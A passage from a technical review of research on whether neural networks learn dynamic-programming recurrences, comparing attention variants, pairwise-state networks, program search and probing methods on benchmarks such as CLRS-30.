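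d_v(t+1) = max over edges (u, v) of { w_uv + d_u(t) }

For any number of steps, there is a network with one layer per step and N heads per layer whose values after layer t are exactly d_v(t). The same is true for a minimum, after a change of sign. But the theorem takes the graph and its edge weights as fixed, so each graph may need a different network. For the edit-distance table of two 64-letter strings, the network would need 4,225 heads in every layer. Like the theorems about ordinary Transformers, this one proves that suitable network weights exist, but not that training finds them.

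Hashemi and colleagues compared Tropical Attention with ordinary softmax and with an adaptive softmax proposed in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, using otherwise identical networks. Each network had one layer with two heads and trained on 100,000 inputs of length 8. One set of tests used inputs of length 64, or 16 for the two graph tasks. Another kept the length at 8 but used larger numbers than in training. A third, which they call adversarial, added a random integer to each input number with probability one half. Each table entry gives ordinary softmax first and Tropical Attention second. The error is the mean squared error, so lower is better, while higher is better for F1.

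| Task | Longer inputs | Larger values | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack value (error) | 41 → 24 | 32 → 23 | 92 → 27 |
| Fewest coins for an amount (error) | 0.84 → 0.19 | 1.06 → 0.21 | 1.36 → 0.67 |
| Floyd–Warshall distances (error) | 37.6 → 20.1 | 81.4 → 59.4 | 48.9 → 29.4 |
| Subset sum, yes or no (F1) | 18% → 80% | 30% → 72% | 2% → 85% |

Tropical Attention had the best score in 29 of the 33 combinations of task and test. One exception was Floyd–Warshall with larger values, where the adaptive softmax was slightly better. The improvements are large, but the networks do not execute the recurrences. On knapsack, the mean squared error is 24, so predictions are typically off by about 5. The trained networks also have only one layer, while the theorem requires one for every step of the dynamic program.

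A network that always gave the same answer could match one of Tropical Attention's best-looking results. In the balanced-partition task, the network receives a list of whole numbers and outputs the smallest possible difference in sum when the list is split into two groups. On lists of length 64, Tropical Attention's mean squared error was 0.25, against 13.48 for ordinary softmax. With 64 numbers between 1 and 10, the answer is almost always 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd, so always answering 0.5 would also give an error of 0.25.

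The test with altered inputs doesn't measure execution, because its correct answers are based on the original numbers. A network that ran the dynamic program perfectly on the altered numbers would often be marked wrong. Larger values are a better test, and the knapsack error on them was still 23.

### A state for every pair of items

Some recurrences, such as those for matrix chain order and Floyd–Warshall, compute each candidate from the values of two earlier cells. Attention that scores one item at a time cannot evaluate such a candidate unless a single item's vector already contains both values.

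*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) keeps a vector R_ik for every ordered pair of items. To update R_ik, the network combines R_ij and R_jk into a candidate for each middle item j, scores each candidate against R_ik, and takes a softmax average over all j. This resembles the Floyd–Warshall recurrence, but the network learns how to combine R_ij and R_jk, and it still averages the candidates instead of taking a minimum. It also processes all middle items at once, while the textbook algorithm introduces them one at a time.

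After training on CLRS-30 inputs of up to 16 items, FloydNet averaged 96.64% on inputs of 64 items, compared with about 80% for the network of Ibarz and colleagues. FloydNet trained on newly generated examples throughout. With a fixed training set, its accuracy was lower on most tasks and dropped from 99% to 27% on one string-matching task. Hints helped on only a few tasks, but these included the dynamic programs for maximum subarray, longest common subsequence, matrix chain order and the optimal binary search tree. The comparison is somewhat biased against hints because the networks with hints had 8 layers and those without had 32 to 80.

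Yu, Zeng and Ye also examined a network trained on maximum subarray, the task of finding the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. Its successive layers tracked the best stretch so far, much as the algorithm does. They caution that this similarity does not prove the network executes the algorithm.

### Three separate causes of failure

Mohsenvand also keeps a state for every pair, but argues that dispersion is only one of three reasons attention fails on larger inputs. The other two are limited resolution, where the learned scores are slightly wrong, and carried error, where a looped network's state drifts. Mohsenvand isolates each of the three in a separate experiment.

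Mohsenvand tested dispersion with the card game SET, in which three cards form a set if every attribute is either the same on all three or different on all three. The attention layer has to detect whether any two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand, so it compares pairs of table cards. Mohsenvand chose the weights by hand, so the layer's mistakes can't be due to a failure of learning. With a temperature tuned for 8 cards (28 pairs), the layer began to make mistakes at 48 cards (1,128 pairs). When the temperature was lowered at a rate set by the logarithm of the number of pairs, the layer was right on every deal up to 364 cards.

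Trained layers failed in the same way. Six layers trained on 8 cards averaged 72.0% accuracy on 364 cards, and three of them were no better than chance. At zero temperature, the same weights reached 99.8%. Multiplying the attention scores by 8, equivalent to dividing the temperature by 8, gave 99.7%.

The experiment on resolution uses sets of items, each with a priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes. The network must name the class of the item with the highest priority. A softmax network trained on sets of 5 to 16 items was right on 17.6% of sets with 4,096 items, or 36.3% at zero temperature. Its score for an item rose with the item's priority but also included a small bonus that depended on the class. Across 20 networks, these bonuses differed by 0.002 to 0.006. The two highest of n random priorities are on average 1/(n+1) apart, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.0002 for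 4,096. Training therefore almost never penalised the bonuses, but they often decided the answer in large sets. Mohsenvand could use the bonuses alone to predict each network's zero-temperature accuracy on 4,096 items to within about half a percentage point.

Giving the network exact comparisons between priorities fixed the problem. For each item, the revised network counts the other items with a higher priority, then chooses the item whose count is zero. Ten training runs all scored at least 99.95% on sets of up to 16,384 items, and the only errors came from ties for the highest priority. A network with the same comparisons but a smooth approximation of the count scored only 42% on 4,096 items, although its weights were almost always right at zero temperature. Because the comparison is built in, the network has little left to learn, so these scores mainly show that training on small sets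 can select the right comparison.

The evidence on carried error comes from depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up. The network has to name each node's parent, the node from which the search reached it. In a looped network that passed real numbers from loop to loop, the margin in favor of the right parent was about 15 at the depths seen in training. Deeper in the search, the margin shrank to between −0.6 and 4.4 across three training runs, and a negative margin means a wrong parent. This shrinkage resembles the drift that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi found in breadth-first search. In a version that passed on only bits (0 or 1), the margin was 10.0 near the start and still 9.1 at depth 63. That version still lost accuracy on graphs of 128 nodes until Mohsenvand also replaced the encoded positions with exact comparisons between them.

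### Passing on only comparisons

Mohsenvand combines the three remedies in one looped network. For each pair (i, j), every item k is a possible middle item. One loop of the comparison-only version has three main steps.

1. A learned test A gives 1 or 0 for the pair (i, k), and another learned test B does so for (k, j). The network counts the middle items that pass both: N(i, j) = Σ_k A(i, k) · B(k, j).
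2. It makes many such counts with different tests and compares them two at a time. For each comparison it passes on only two bits, which record whether one count is larger and whether the two are equal.
3. It discards the old vector for each pair and builds a new one from the original input and the bits.

For example, one count might be the number of routes from i to j through one other town, and another the number of routes back. If the counts are 3 and 1, the network passes on two bits, "larger" and "not equal", just as it would for 300 and 100. Wrong candidates that fail the tests add nothing, however many there are. The input numbers are stored separately and affect the state only through exact comparisons, so replacing them with others in the same relative order cannot change an answer that depends only on that order.

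Yes-or-no tests make training difficult because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero. Mohsenvand therefore uses the exact test to compute the output but treats it as a smooth curve when adjusting the weights. The network is trained only on final answers. On most tasks, it stops when another pass through its loop changes nothing.

A mixed version only partly follows this design. Half of its channels count and compare as above. The other half find the best middle item and pass on its strength, a real number between 0 and 1. The input's numbers enter the state directly, and the state carries over from loop to loop, so errors can still carry over too.

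### CLRS-30 without hints

On CLRS-30, the mixed version averaged 97.04% over three training runs, with a separate network for each task. FloydNet's published average is 96.64%, but ten of its thirty scores come from networks trained with hints. Without hints, FloydNet averages 94.81%. A single mixed network trained on all thirty tasks reached 97.20%.

Mohsenvand had tried earlier designs on the official test inputs, which could have inflated the results. The shared network scored 97.06% on newly generated inputs, so any inflation was small.

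The average is a poor measure of performance on dynamic programming, because the benchmark includes many sorting and graph tasks on which both systems have perfect or near-perfect scores. These are the scores on tasks that fill cells by a recurrence.

| Task | Mixed network, no hints | FloydNet, no hints | FloydNet, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum subarray | 87.86% | 80.57% | 86.20% |
| Longest common subsequence | 95.66% | 86.10% | 95.70% |
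| Matrix chain order | 99.80% | 85.15% | 91.50% |
| Optimal binary search tree | 82.71% | 74.50% | 82.87% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 99.71% | 96.20% | 96.20% |
| Bellman–Ford | 99.67% | 100.00% | 100.00% |

The mixed network had three of its weakest results on the benchmark among the top four tasks. Training did not find the recurrence for the optimal binary search tree. The comparison-only version was right on every test input for nine of the twelve tasks whose answers depend only on how numbers compare. None of these twelve is a dynamic program, because dynamic programs also have to add costs.

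The scores also measure the share of individual cells that are correct, not the share of whole tables. A table for about 64 matrices has roughly 2,000 cells with a split to choose, so even 99.80% accuracy on matrix chain order leaves an average of at least four wrong cells per table. If the errors were independent, only about 2% of tables would be entirely right.

The number of loops is another reason to doubt that the mixed network executes this recurrence. The network ran for eight loops on each input, but following the recurrence directly for 60 matrices would take about 60, because the cost for 60 matrices in a row depends on the costs for 59, which depend on the costs for 58, and so on. The network must have found most of the splits in some other way.

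Keeping a state for every pair seems to matter for these tasks. A version that kept one state per item came within half a percentage point of the pairwise model's accuracy on twelve tasks, including Bellman–Ford and all the sorting algorithms. On the other eighteen, which include the top four in the table and Floyd–Warshall, it averaged 61%, compared with 97% for the pairwise model. Bellman–Ford needs only one distance per node, while most of the eighteen fill a table indexed by two items. This experiment used a single training run.

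A large language model did much better on whole answers. Mohsenvand gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, text versions of eight inputs from each of eight CLRS-30 tasks, including longest common subsequence and Bellman–Ford. The model had no tools, and each prompt included two worked examples of the same task and size. It answered all 64 questions exactly when the inputs had 16 items, and 63 of 64 when they had 64 items. On the larger graph problems, it wrote between 3,759 and 23,575 tokens per answer. Eight inputs per task are too few to measure reliability, since a model that is right 90% of the time would answer all eight correctly in 43% of such tests. Even so, these results are much better than the failures Dziri and colleagues recorded in 2023.

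### A map 63 roads deep

The shortest routes in the official Bellman–Ford test are only 4 to 7 roads long, so this test, like the one for breadth-first search, requires few repetitions of the update. Mohsenvand ran the networks, already trained on small graphs, on a map of 250 towns, where the farthest town is 63 roads from the source and 168 towns are at least 40 roads away. For each town, the network must output the parent, which is the previous town on the shortest route from the source.

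The comparison-only version extended its routes by one road per loop. In all three training runs, it got every parent right from loop 63 onwards, and it stopped changing after 71 or 72 loops. At loop 71, the three mixed networks got 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 parents right. Two of them got none of the 168 distant towns right. All their errors were at least 27 roads from the source, while no route in training was longer than 15 roads.

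More loops made the mixed networks worse. Their accuracies peaked at 54%, 62% and 89% after 2, 3 and 19 loops, respectively, then fell to 23%, 11% and 54% by loop 80, and their states never settled. The same networks had averaged 99.67% on the official test.

In the comparison-only version, fixed code did Bellman–Ford's additions and minimums for every starting town at once, so the perfect score on this map is not evidence that training discovered the algorithm. The network had to learn which middle towns to admit and how to use comparisons between route lengths to identify the parent. If it admits every town, the code alone computes all the distances correctly. Mohsenvand built in similar rules for six graph tasks, left the results out of the 97.04% average, and treats them as an upper limit on what learned arithmetic could achieve. All the roads on the 250-town map also have the same length,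 so the test measures repetition over many steps more than arithmetic.

Another experiment, without built-in sums, trained networks on eleven tasks together and tested them on long, chain-shaped graphs of 64 nodes. A mixed network predicted 50.9% of the Bellman–Ford parents correctly, barely more than the roughly 49% that marking every node as unreachable would score. A network with a mixed half and a comparison-only half scored 77.3%, and a variant designed to join routes found in earlier loops scored 96.8%. Passing on comparisons therefore helped with depth even without built-in addition, although each design was trained only once and none was exact.

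The pair states in FloydNet and Mohsenvand's network increase computing time. Every update goes through all triples of items, as in Dudzik and Veličković's design for Floyd–Warshall, so the work grows with the cube of the number of items. If each letter of two 64-letter strings is an item, one loop examines 128³, or about 2.1 million, combinations in each channel. The ordinary edit-distance program examines about 12,000 candidates for the entire table, three for each of its 4,096 cells.

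## One recurrence for every cell, or a separate fit for each example

A recurrence has to produce every cell of every table with the same few operations. If it gets one kind of cell wrong, any change made to fix those cells affects the others too. Training lowers a neural network's average error over the examples, and the network can reach a low average by treating short and long inputs differently, or by getting common cases right and rare ones wrong. A short rule that fits thousands of cells is therefore unlikely to do so by accident, but a network with more than a hundred thousand weights can fit them without learning a single rule that covers them all.

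### The optimal search tree

Mohsenvand reports a case where training did not find a short rule that fits every cell. The task is the optimal binary search tree, one of the dynamic programs in CLRS-30. A binary search tree stores keys in sorted order. A search compares its target with the key at the root, goes left if the target is smaller or right if it is larger, and repeats. Keys near the root take the fewest steps to find, so the best tree generally puts frequently searched keys there.

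Let p_i be the number of searches for key i, and q_i the number of searches for something missing that would fall just after key i, with q_0 for anything before the first key. The recurrence has two lines:

W(i, j) = W(i, j−1) + p_j + q_j

E(i, j) = min over i ≤ r ≤ j of { E(i, r−1) + E(r+1, j) } + W(i, j)

W(i, j) is the total number of searches that fall in the interval from key i to key j, and E(i, j) is the fewest total steps they can take. All of these searches pass through the root r, which takes W(i, j) steps in total, and those that do not stop there continue in the best tree on one side. For an empty interval just before key i, both W and E equal q_{i−1}.

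Suppose users search for key A five times, B four times and C three times, and once for something in each of the four gaps.

| Interval | W | Cost with each possible root | E | Best root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | A: 1 + 1 + 7 = 9 | 9 | A |
| B | 6 | B: 1 + 1 + 6 = 8 | 8 | B |
| C | 5 | C: 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 | 7 | C |
| A to B | 12 | A: 1 + 8 + 12 = 21; B: 9 + 1 + 12 = 22 | 21 | A |
| B to C | 10 | B: 1 + 7 + 10 = 18; C: 8 + 1 + 10 = 19 | 18 | B |
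| A to C | 16 | A: 1 + 18 + 16 = 35; B: 9 + 7 + 16 = 32; C: 21 + 1 + 16 = 38 | 32 | B |

The benchmark's target output is the last column. A network that always chose the most frequently searched key would be right on five of the six intervals and wrong only on the full one, where B is the best root although A is searched more often. It could then learn corrections for some of the exceptions, each of which would lower its training error. A mistake in the recurrence has much wider effects. Without the term W(i, j), every tree over these three keys would have a cost of 4, and the recurrence would not determine a root for any interval with more than one key.

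### What thousands of cells can rule out

Sixteen keys have 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 intervals, so 200 inputs of that size would give 27,200 roots for one recurrence to match. But these cells constrain the rule less than 27,200 independent examples would. Sixteen of the 136 intervals contain a single key, which must be the root. Neighbouring intervals share all but one key and often have the same root. All 136 answers also depend on the same 33 search counts, so a rule that fails only for unusual counts might be wrong in many cells of one table and correct throughout the other 199.

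Mohsenvand's mixed network had far more training data than this, with 80,000 inputs at each of five sizes from 4 to 16 keys, or about 26 million intervals. In three training runs it scored between 77.9% and 85.2% on inputs of 64 keys. Each of those tables has 2,080 intervals, so the average table had hundreds of wrong roots. Even a search-tree table with only ten keys had a wrong root, which was the networks' only error when Mohsenvand illustrated all thirty tasks with one small input each.

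A different method found the recurrence from 200 inputs. Instead of adjusting weights, Mohsenvand listed every program in a small grammar and tested each one. A program in this grammar can assign a number to each step from one key to the next, made from p, q, both or neither. It can also build one or two tables. Each table starts with 0, p or q on its diagonal and grows by a single line:

T(i, j) ← min { T(i, j), min over k of [ X(i, k) + Y(k, j) ] + Z(i, j) }

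X and Y can each be the list of steps, one of the tables, or one of the tables read one key later. Z can be a table or nothing. For each interval, the program returns the k selected in its last line.

The grammar contains 219,672 programs. Mohsenvand ran each on 40 training inputs at each of the sizes 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16, and kept a program only if it gave the right root for all 13,240 intervals in those inputs. Six programs passed, all of them ways of writing the recurrence above. Each builds the interval weight by starting from q and adding p + q at each step, then builds the cost table from the weight, the table itself, and the same table read one key later. The programs differ in how they break ties and in the cost table's starting values, which add the same amount to every tree over an interval and so never change the best root. All six gave the right root for all 66,560 intervals in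 the official test, so they had perfect exact match on its 32 tables of 64 keys.

The search took three seconds on one processor. Searching a larger grammar of 1,357,824 programs took 18 seconds and found twelve that fit. These were again the same recurrence, with one more way of forming the interval weight.

A standard counting argument bounds the error rate of programs that pass all 200 inputs. A program that gets a fraction ε of tables wrong passes 200 independent inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^200. The chance that at least one such program in the grammar passes is at most 219,672 × (1 − ε)^200, which is below 5% when ε is 7.4%. So, with 95% confidence, every surviving program is right on at least about 92.6% of tables like those in the sample. If the 13,240 intervals were independent, the same calculation would limit the error to 0.12% of intervals.

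A network with more than 150,000 weights has so many possible settings that this argument guarantees almost nothing, even with 400,000 inputs. Networks often do much better than such bounds, but a good fit to the training cells is weaker evidence that a network has the right rule. The bound also doesn't cover tables of 64 keys, which are larger than any in the sample. The evidence for those tables is that the surviving programs use the same two lines at every size and passed the test.

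Mohsenvand wrote the grammar knowing the answer, so it contained the right program by construction. The result shows that no other rule in the grammar matches the training data, so 200 small inputs can single out the recurrence, but not that this kind of search would discover an unknown one. The grammar also contains only programs of one shape, so the inputs did not need to distinguish the recurrence from the lookup tables and special cases that a network can learn. It excludes even a familiar dynamic program, matrix chain order, because that program's extra term is a product of three numbers.

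### When the recurrence is supplied

The network might have failed on search trees for a reason unrelated to the recurrence, such as being unable to read out the answer. Mohsenvand checked this on three dynamic programs: maximum subarray, longest common subsequence and the optimal search tree. In a comparison-only network, fixed code chose which numbers to add and included every middle item as a candidate, so the network did not have to learn the recurrence. It still had to learn the input encoding, the other comparisons and the read-out. All seven networks tested in this form were exact.

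In a second set of runs, the code still specified the sums, but the network had to learn which middle items to include, starting from a random initialization. The table compares these runs with the mixed network, which has a different design and no built-in recurrence.

| Task | Mixed network, nothing supplied | Sums supplied, admission learned |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum subarray | 87.86% | 45.95% |
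| Longest common subsequence | 95.66% | 97.85% |
| Optimal search tree | 82.71% | 74.61% |

A test that admitted every candidate would have completed the recurrence, as it did in the exact networks. Training did not produce even this solution on any of the three tasks. On two of them, the network with a partly built recurrence scored lower than one with no recurrence. This may be because wrongly excluding a candidate gives a wrong cost, which then enters the costs of larger intervals. Correcting a single test may therefore bring little improvement until the others are right too. The same network is exact with different settings, so expressivity is not the obstacle.

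### Sharing a rule across lengths

One way to test whether a network uses the same rule for every length is to measure how much data it needs. Examples of length 5 should help it learn length 10 if one rule covers both, but not if it learns a separate solution for each length.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, tested this in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by m. It has a one-line recurrence, s_k = (s_{k−1} + x_k) mod m, in which s_k is the remainder after k numbers. For each length n, they found N_n, the smallest number of examples with which at least one of 15 training runs learned the task at that length alone. They also found N_joint, the number needed to learn all lengths from 2 to L together, and defined the sharing factor

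κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint

If κ is well above 1, training on examples of one length helps the network learn the others. A value near 1 suggests that the network learns a separate solution for each length, and a value below 1 means that training a separate network for each length would take less data than training one network on all of them.

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared Transformers with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward only a fixed-size hidden state. A recurrent network has to update its state as each number arrives, much as the recurrence does, while a Transformer can look back at the whole list and recompute the answer in some other way. The table shows how many examples were needed for sums modulo 5, and the LSTM in it is a widely used recurrent network.

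| Network | Training targets | Length 10 only | Lengths 2 to 10 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | all partial sums, written after the list | 30 | about 1,100 |
| LSTM | a partial sum at each number | 70 | 107 |
| LSTM | the final sum only | about 5,900 | 707 |

The Transformer learned any single length from very few examples but needed over 30 times as many for the mixture of lengths. Its sharing factor was 0.28, and it was also about 1 or lower with the other kinds of target. The LSTM trained only on final sums learned the mixture from about an eighth of the data it needed for length 10 alone, presumably because short lists made the update easier to learn. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found that only the networks with high sharing factors generalised to longer sequences.

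The sharing factor measures data requirements, so it gives only indirect evidence of how a model computes its answer. A Transformer might need extra examples to learn how to locate each number in lists of different lengths, even if it then adds them in the same way. The result also depends on the format. When the recurrent networks had to write all the partial sums after reading the list, their sharing factor fell to about 1, probably because they could not remember the whole list. The Transformers of Zhou and colleagues that counted correctly over sequences twice as long as those in training must have used something common to all those lengths. The low factors therefore describe only Transformers on this kind of task and format.

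Repeating the same weights does not guarantee that a network learns one rule for every list size. Mohsenvand trained comparison-only looped networks to find the middle value of a list with quickselect, using lists of 4, 7, 11, 13 and 16 numbers. They gave wrong answers at sizes in between, such as 12, and two of them averaged 16% accuracy on lists of 64. Testing only on the five training sizes would not have revealed the problem. Adding the eight missing sizes, and also training the network to answer from an earlier loop, gave 100% accuracy in five runs.

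### Two ways to sort

Even networks with the same design, training data and training score can learn different rules. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer Transformers to write 16 numbers in increasing order. The same rule applies to every output, which is the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one. Sorting is not a dynamic program, but this rule takes a minimum over candidates, as many recurrences do.

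The training runs differed only in their random starting weights. All reached 100% accuracy, and training continued until the error was near zero. Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Accuracy on whole lists either stayed perfect or fell to almost zero. They call the networks that do not need the second layer single-stage, and the others two-stage. Only the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly.

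A single-stage network attends most strongly to the right next number but also gives weight to several slightly larger ones. Its later layers appear to choose among these candidates, which works when the numbers are well spread out but not when they are close together. If 16 numbers are drawn from a range of 1 to 512, a given number's immediate successor is also in the list only about 3% of the time. With 256 numbers, it is there half the time. Single-stage networks fail on consecutive numbers even in short lists, so the failure was already present at the training length, but random test lists almost never exposed it.

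In two-stage networks, the two attention layers handle different gaps between the current number and the next. The first layer can handle small gaps, since removing the second often leaves the network correct when the next number is only one larger. The second layer handles large gaps. At medium gaps, the first layer seems to supply an upper limit for the next number, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. To test this, Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number. The second layer's attention usually moved with it and stayed between the current number and the chosen one. At typical gaps, the second layer attended most strongly to the right number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

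The more complicated sorting solution is the better one, but this is not true of every task. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks to find the minimum of a list, single-stage solutions generalised better to longer lists. On a task of making change with the largest coins first, networks that depended more on the second layer tended to generalise better, though the relationship was weaker. Neither a perfect training score nor the number of layers a solution uses is therefore enough to predict whether it will work on longer inputs. For sorting, the starting weights determined which solution the network learned, and Gatmiry and colleagues could steer training towards either one by changing the scale of those weights in different layers.

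### Matching the data to the network

Training data can also determine which solution a network learns. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues proved that a simplified Transformer with L layers can decide whether two nodes are connected in graphs of diameter up to 3^L, or 9 for two layers. The diameter is the largest distance, in steps, between any two connected nodes. The method is equivalent to taking powers of the adjacency matrix, the table that records which nodes share an edge. The k-th power counts the k-step walks between each pair of nodes.

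Ye and colleagues analysed training and proved that graphs within this limit push the network towards the algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. This is to be expected, because training lowers the error example by example. On a graph that is too deep, the algorithm runs out of layers before it reaches some connected nodes, but the training answer still marks them as connected. The network can lower its error by guessing that nodes with many edges are connected to each other. In experiments, restricting the training graphs to those within the limit made both the simplified and the standard Transformers learn the exact algorithm. More varied data, which often helps generalisation, can therefore hurt it if the data includes cases that the network cannot solve.

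Too much capacity can also be a problem. Mohsenvand trained looped networks on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving two of them. The conditions are contradictory if chains of implications force a variable to be both true and false. Each loop can join two chains into one twice as long, so the number of loops needed grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. Training used problems with at most 16 variables, and half the test problems had no solution, so guessing would score 50%.

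With 9 to 12 loops for the largest training problems, a network learned to find contradictions only up to about 24 to 31 implications deep and scored 55% on problems with 500 variables. A lower learning rate alone raised this to 68%. With the lower rate and only 7 or 8 loops, the score was 100% in two runs and 99.2% in a third. The tighter limit probably left too few loops for slower methods of joining chains to fit the training examples, so only the doubling method worked.

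If a training set is consistent with more than one rule, separately trained networks may disagree on new inputs. Mohsenvand used such disagreements to find missing training examples for the strong-components task, which groups the nodes of a directed graph that can all reach one another. Starting from 16-node training graphs, the method changed one edge at a time and kept the graphs on which three saved networks disagreed. Training on an equal mix of these and ordinary graphs raised the score on 64-node graphs from 90.0% to 97.1%. Graphs that Mohsenvand designed by hand, after working out the networks' errors, raised it to 98.2%. The automatic method can find only errors that show up on small graphs, and most of the remaining errors did not.

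### Recovering a hidden part of the rule

A network that fits each kind of case separately should fail on a case whose answer it never sees. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested this with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that computes each cell's next value from its current value and its neighbours' values. The successive rows, stacked in order, form a table that the rule fills in, much like the recurrence in a dynamic program. In the main experiment, a cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells (itself and its two neighbours) are 1.

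| Left, centre, right | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gray removed one of these eight entries from the training targets wherever it occurred. Changing any single bit of a pattern changes the answer, so the patterns most similar to the hidden one always have the opposite answer. If the hidden pattern is 111, for example, its nearest neighbours are 011, 101 and 110, which all give 0, while the right answer is 1. Gray proved that nearest-neighbour prediction and several other similarity-based methods must therefore get the hidden entry wrong.

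The two-layer Transformer in this experiment predicted four consecutive steps, using its own predictions as the input to each next step. If it gave the wrong value for 111, that value would be used to calculate three cells in the next row, and the training targets for those cells would usually reveal an error. Gray confirmed with an equation solver that two steps contain enough information to determine all the hidden values, while one step contains no information about them.

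The network still often failed. After 50 passes through the training data, it recovered the missing entry in 8 of 80 runs. On the patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60 runs after 220 passes. Accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until the network was right on about 85% of the visible cells, then rose sharply. Before that point, the network's other mistakes probably obscured the errors from the hidden entry.

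A wider rule with 32 patterns, eight of them hidden, was easier to learn because the other 24 remained visible. Gray used this rule to test which part of the training mattered.

| Training method | Accuracy on hidden patterns | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, passing on probabilities | 96.7% | 10 of 10 |
| Four steps, rounding each prediction to 0 or 1 | 65.5% | 1 of 10 |
| One step | 63.1% | 0 of 10 |

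Always giving the most common hidden value would score 62.5%, so networks trained on one step learned essentially nothing about the hidden patterns from the form of the visible ones. The successful networks recovered the hidden values because wrong values caused errors later, which gave training an indirect signal. This is evidence that training can fill a gap in a rule when other cells depend on the missing part, but it does not show that a network will prefer the simplest rule that fits. In edit distance or knapsack, the indirect signal might be weaker because a minimum or maximum can discard a wrong value before it affects any visible cell.

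Gray also fitted a polynomial in the three bits to the outputs of two networks that recovered the hidden entry perfectly, and found large terms that combine several bits. The fit adds little to the finding that the networks' answers were right, because a polynomial with eight coefficients can exactly reproduce any three-bit rule, which has eight entries.

In another experiment, Gray trained Transformers on pairs of operations, such as XOR followed by OR, applied to whole numbers from 0 to 63. Seven operations gave 49 possible pairs, and each network saw 48 of them. The input included a worked example, which the network had to use to identify the two operations before applying them to a new number. Networks did better on the missing pair than any similarity-based method, and removing the intermediate results from the training targets roughly halved their accuracy. Each network had seen every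 operation many times in other pairs, so it had to recombine known steps, whereas in the cellular automaton experiment part of the step itself was missing.

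## What probes and interventions find inside trained networks

Networks can compute the same answers in different ways, as with the two sorting solutions of Gatmiry and colleagues. To find out how a trained network computes its answers, researchers use probes to read values from its activations, then intervene on the network to test whether it uses those values.

### Reading a cell and replacing it

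Suppose a network has to find the largest possible sum along a path through a grid of numbers. The path starts at the top left, ends at the bottom right and moves only right or down. If W(i, j) is the number in row i and column j, the best sum of any path to that square is

S(i, j) = max { S(i−1, j), S(i, j−1) } + W(i, j)

Squares in the top row and left column have only one earlier neighbour, so they use that one. For a grid with rows 1 3 1, 4 2 5 and 1 6 1, the table of best sums has rows 1 4 5, 5 7 12 and 6 13 14, and the answer is 14.

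To look for the middle cell's value inside the network, a researcher runs the network on many grids, records its activations, and fits a probe that predicts S(2, 2) from them. The probe is usually linear, meaning it only multiplies activations by weights and adds the results, so it can do little of the computation itself. If the probe outputs 7 for this grid and is just as accurate on new grids, the activations contain the cell's value or something closely correlated with it.

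The researcher then changes the activations so that the probe outputs a different number, and lets the network continue. Another method, activation patching, replaces the activations with those from a run on a different input. With either method, the researcher can use the recurrence to predict the result.

| Cell | Original value | After setting S(2, 2) to 10 | After setting S(2, 2) to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
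| S(2, 3) | 12 | 15 | 10 |
| S(3, 2) | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| S(3, 3), the answer | 14 | 17 | 13 |

The first edit raises the middle cell and all three later cells by 3. A network that added any change to every later cell would pass this test. The second edit lowers the middle cell by 5 but the later cells by only 2, 1 and 1, because the maximum switches to the other neighbour. The other five cells should not change in either case.

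### Stored cells in a parsing network

An early search for a dynamic-programming table inside Transformers used grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks with about 86 million weights to predict the next symbol in strings from artificial context-free grammars. The strings were typically 200 to 350 symbols long, and the harder grammars used only three different symbols, so short stretches were ambiguous and a parser would generally need a table. Let DP(i, j, a) be 1 if the grammar symbol a can generate the stretch from position i + 1 to position j. If a rule rewrites a as b followed by c, then

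DP(k, j, a) = 1 if DP(k, i, b) = 1 and DP(i, j, c) = 1 for some i between k and j

The training strings contained no grammar symbols and no markers between the stretches those symbols covered. Allen-Zhu and Li fitted linear probes to the last layer to predict which grammar symbol covered each position at each level of the parse tree. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the hardest grammar for three networks. In the second network, each attention head always took an unweighted average over a preset number of preceding symbols.

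| Network | Lowest level | Next | Next | Next | Nearest the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, relative positions | 100% | 97.5% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 93.5% |
| Fixed averages | 100% | 98.2% | 95.8% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| Untrained | 71.3% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 59.1% | 68.6% |

The probe did better on the trained networks than on the untrained ones, so its accuracy came mostly from what the networks learned in training rather than from the probe itself. At the end of a stretch, the probe needed only the activations at that position or right next to it, so the networks stored each symbol about where a left-to-right parser could first identify it.

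The probes covered only the cells on the correct parse tree. A string of 300 symbols has roughly 200 such cells but about 45,000 stretches, and some stretches fit a grammar symbol without belonging to the final parse. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that the cells on the tree are enough to certify that a string is grammatical. But a program filling the table from left to right generally has to compute other cells too, because the cells on the tree are not yet known.

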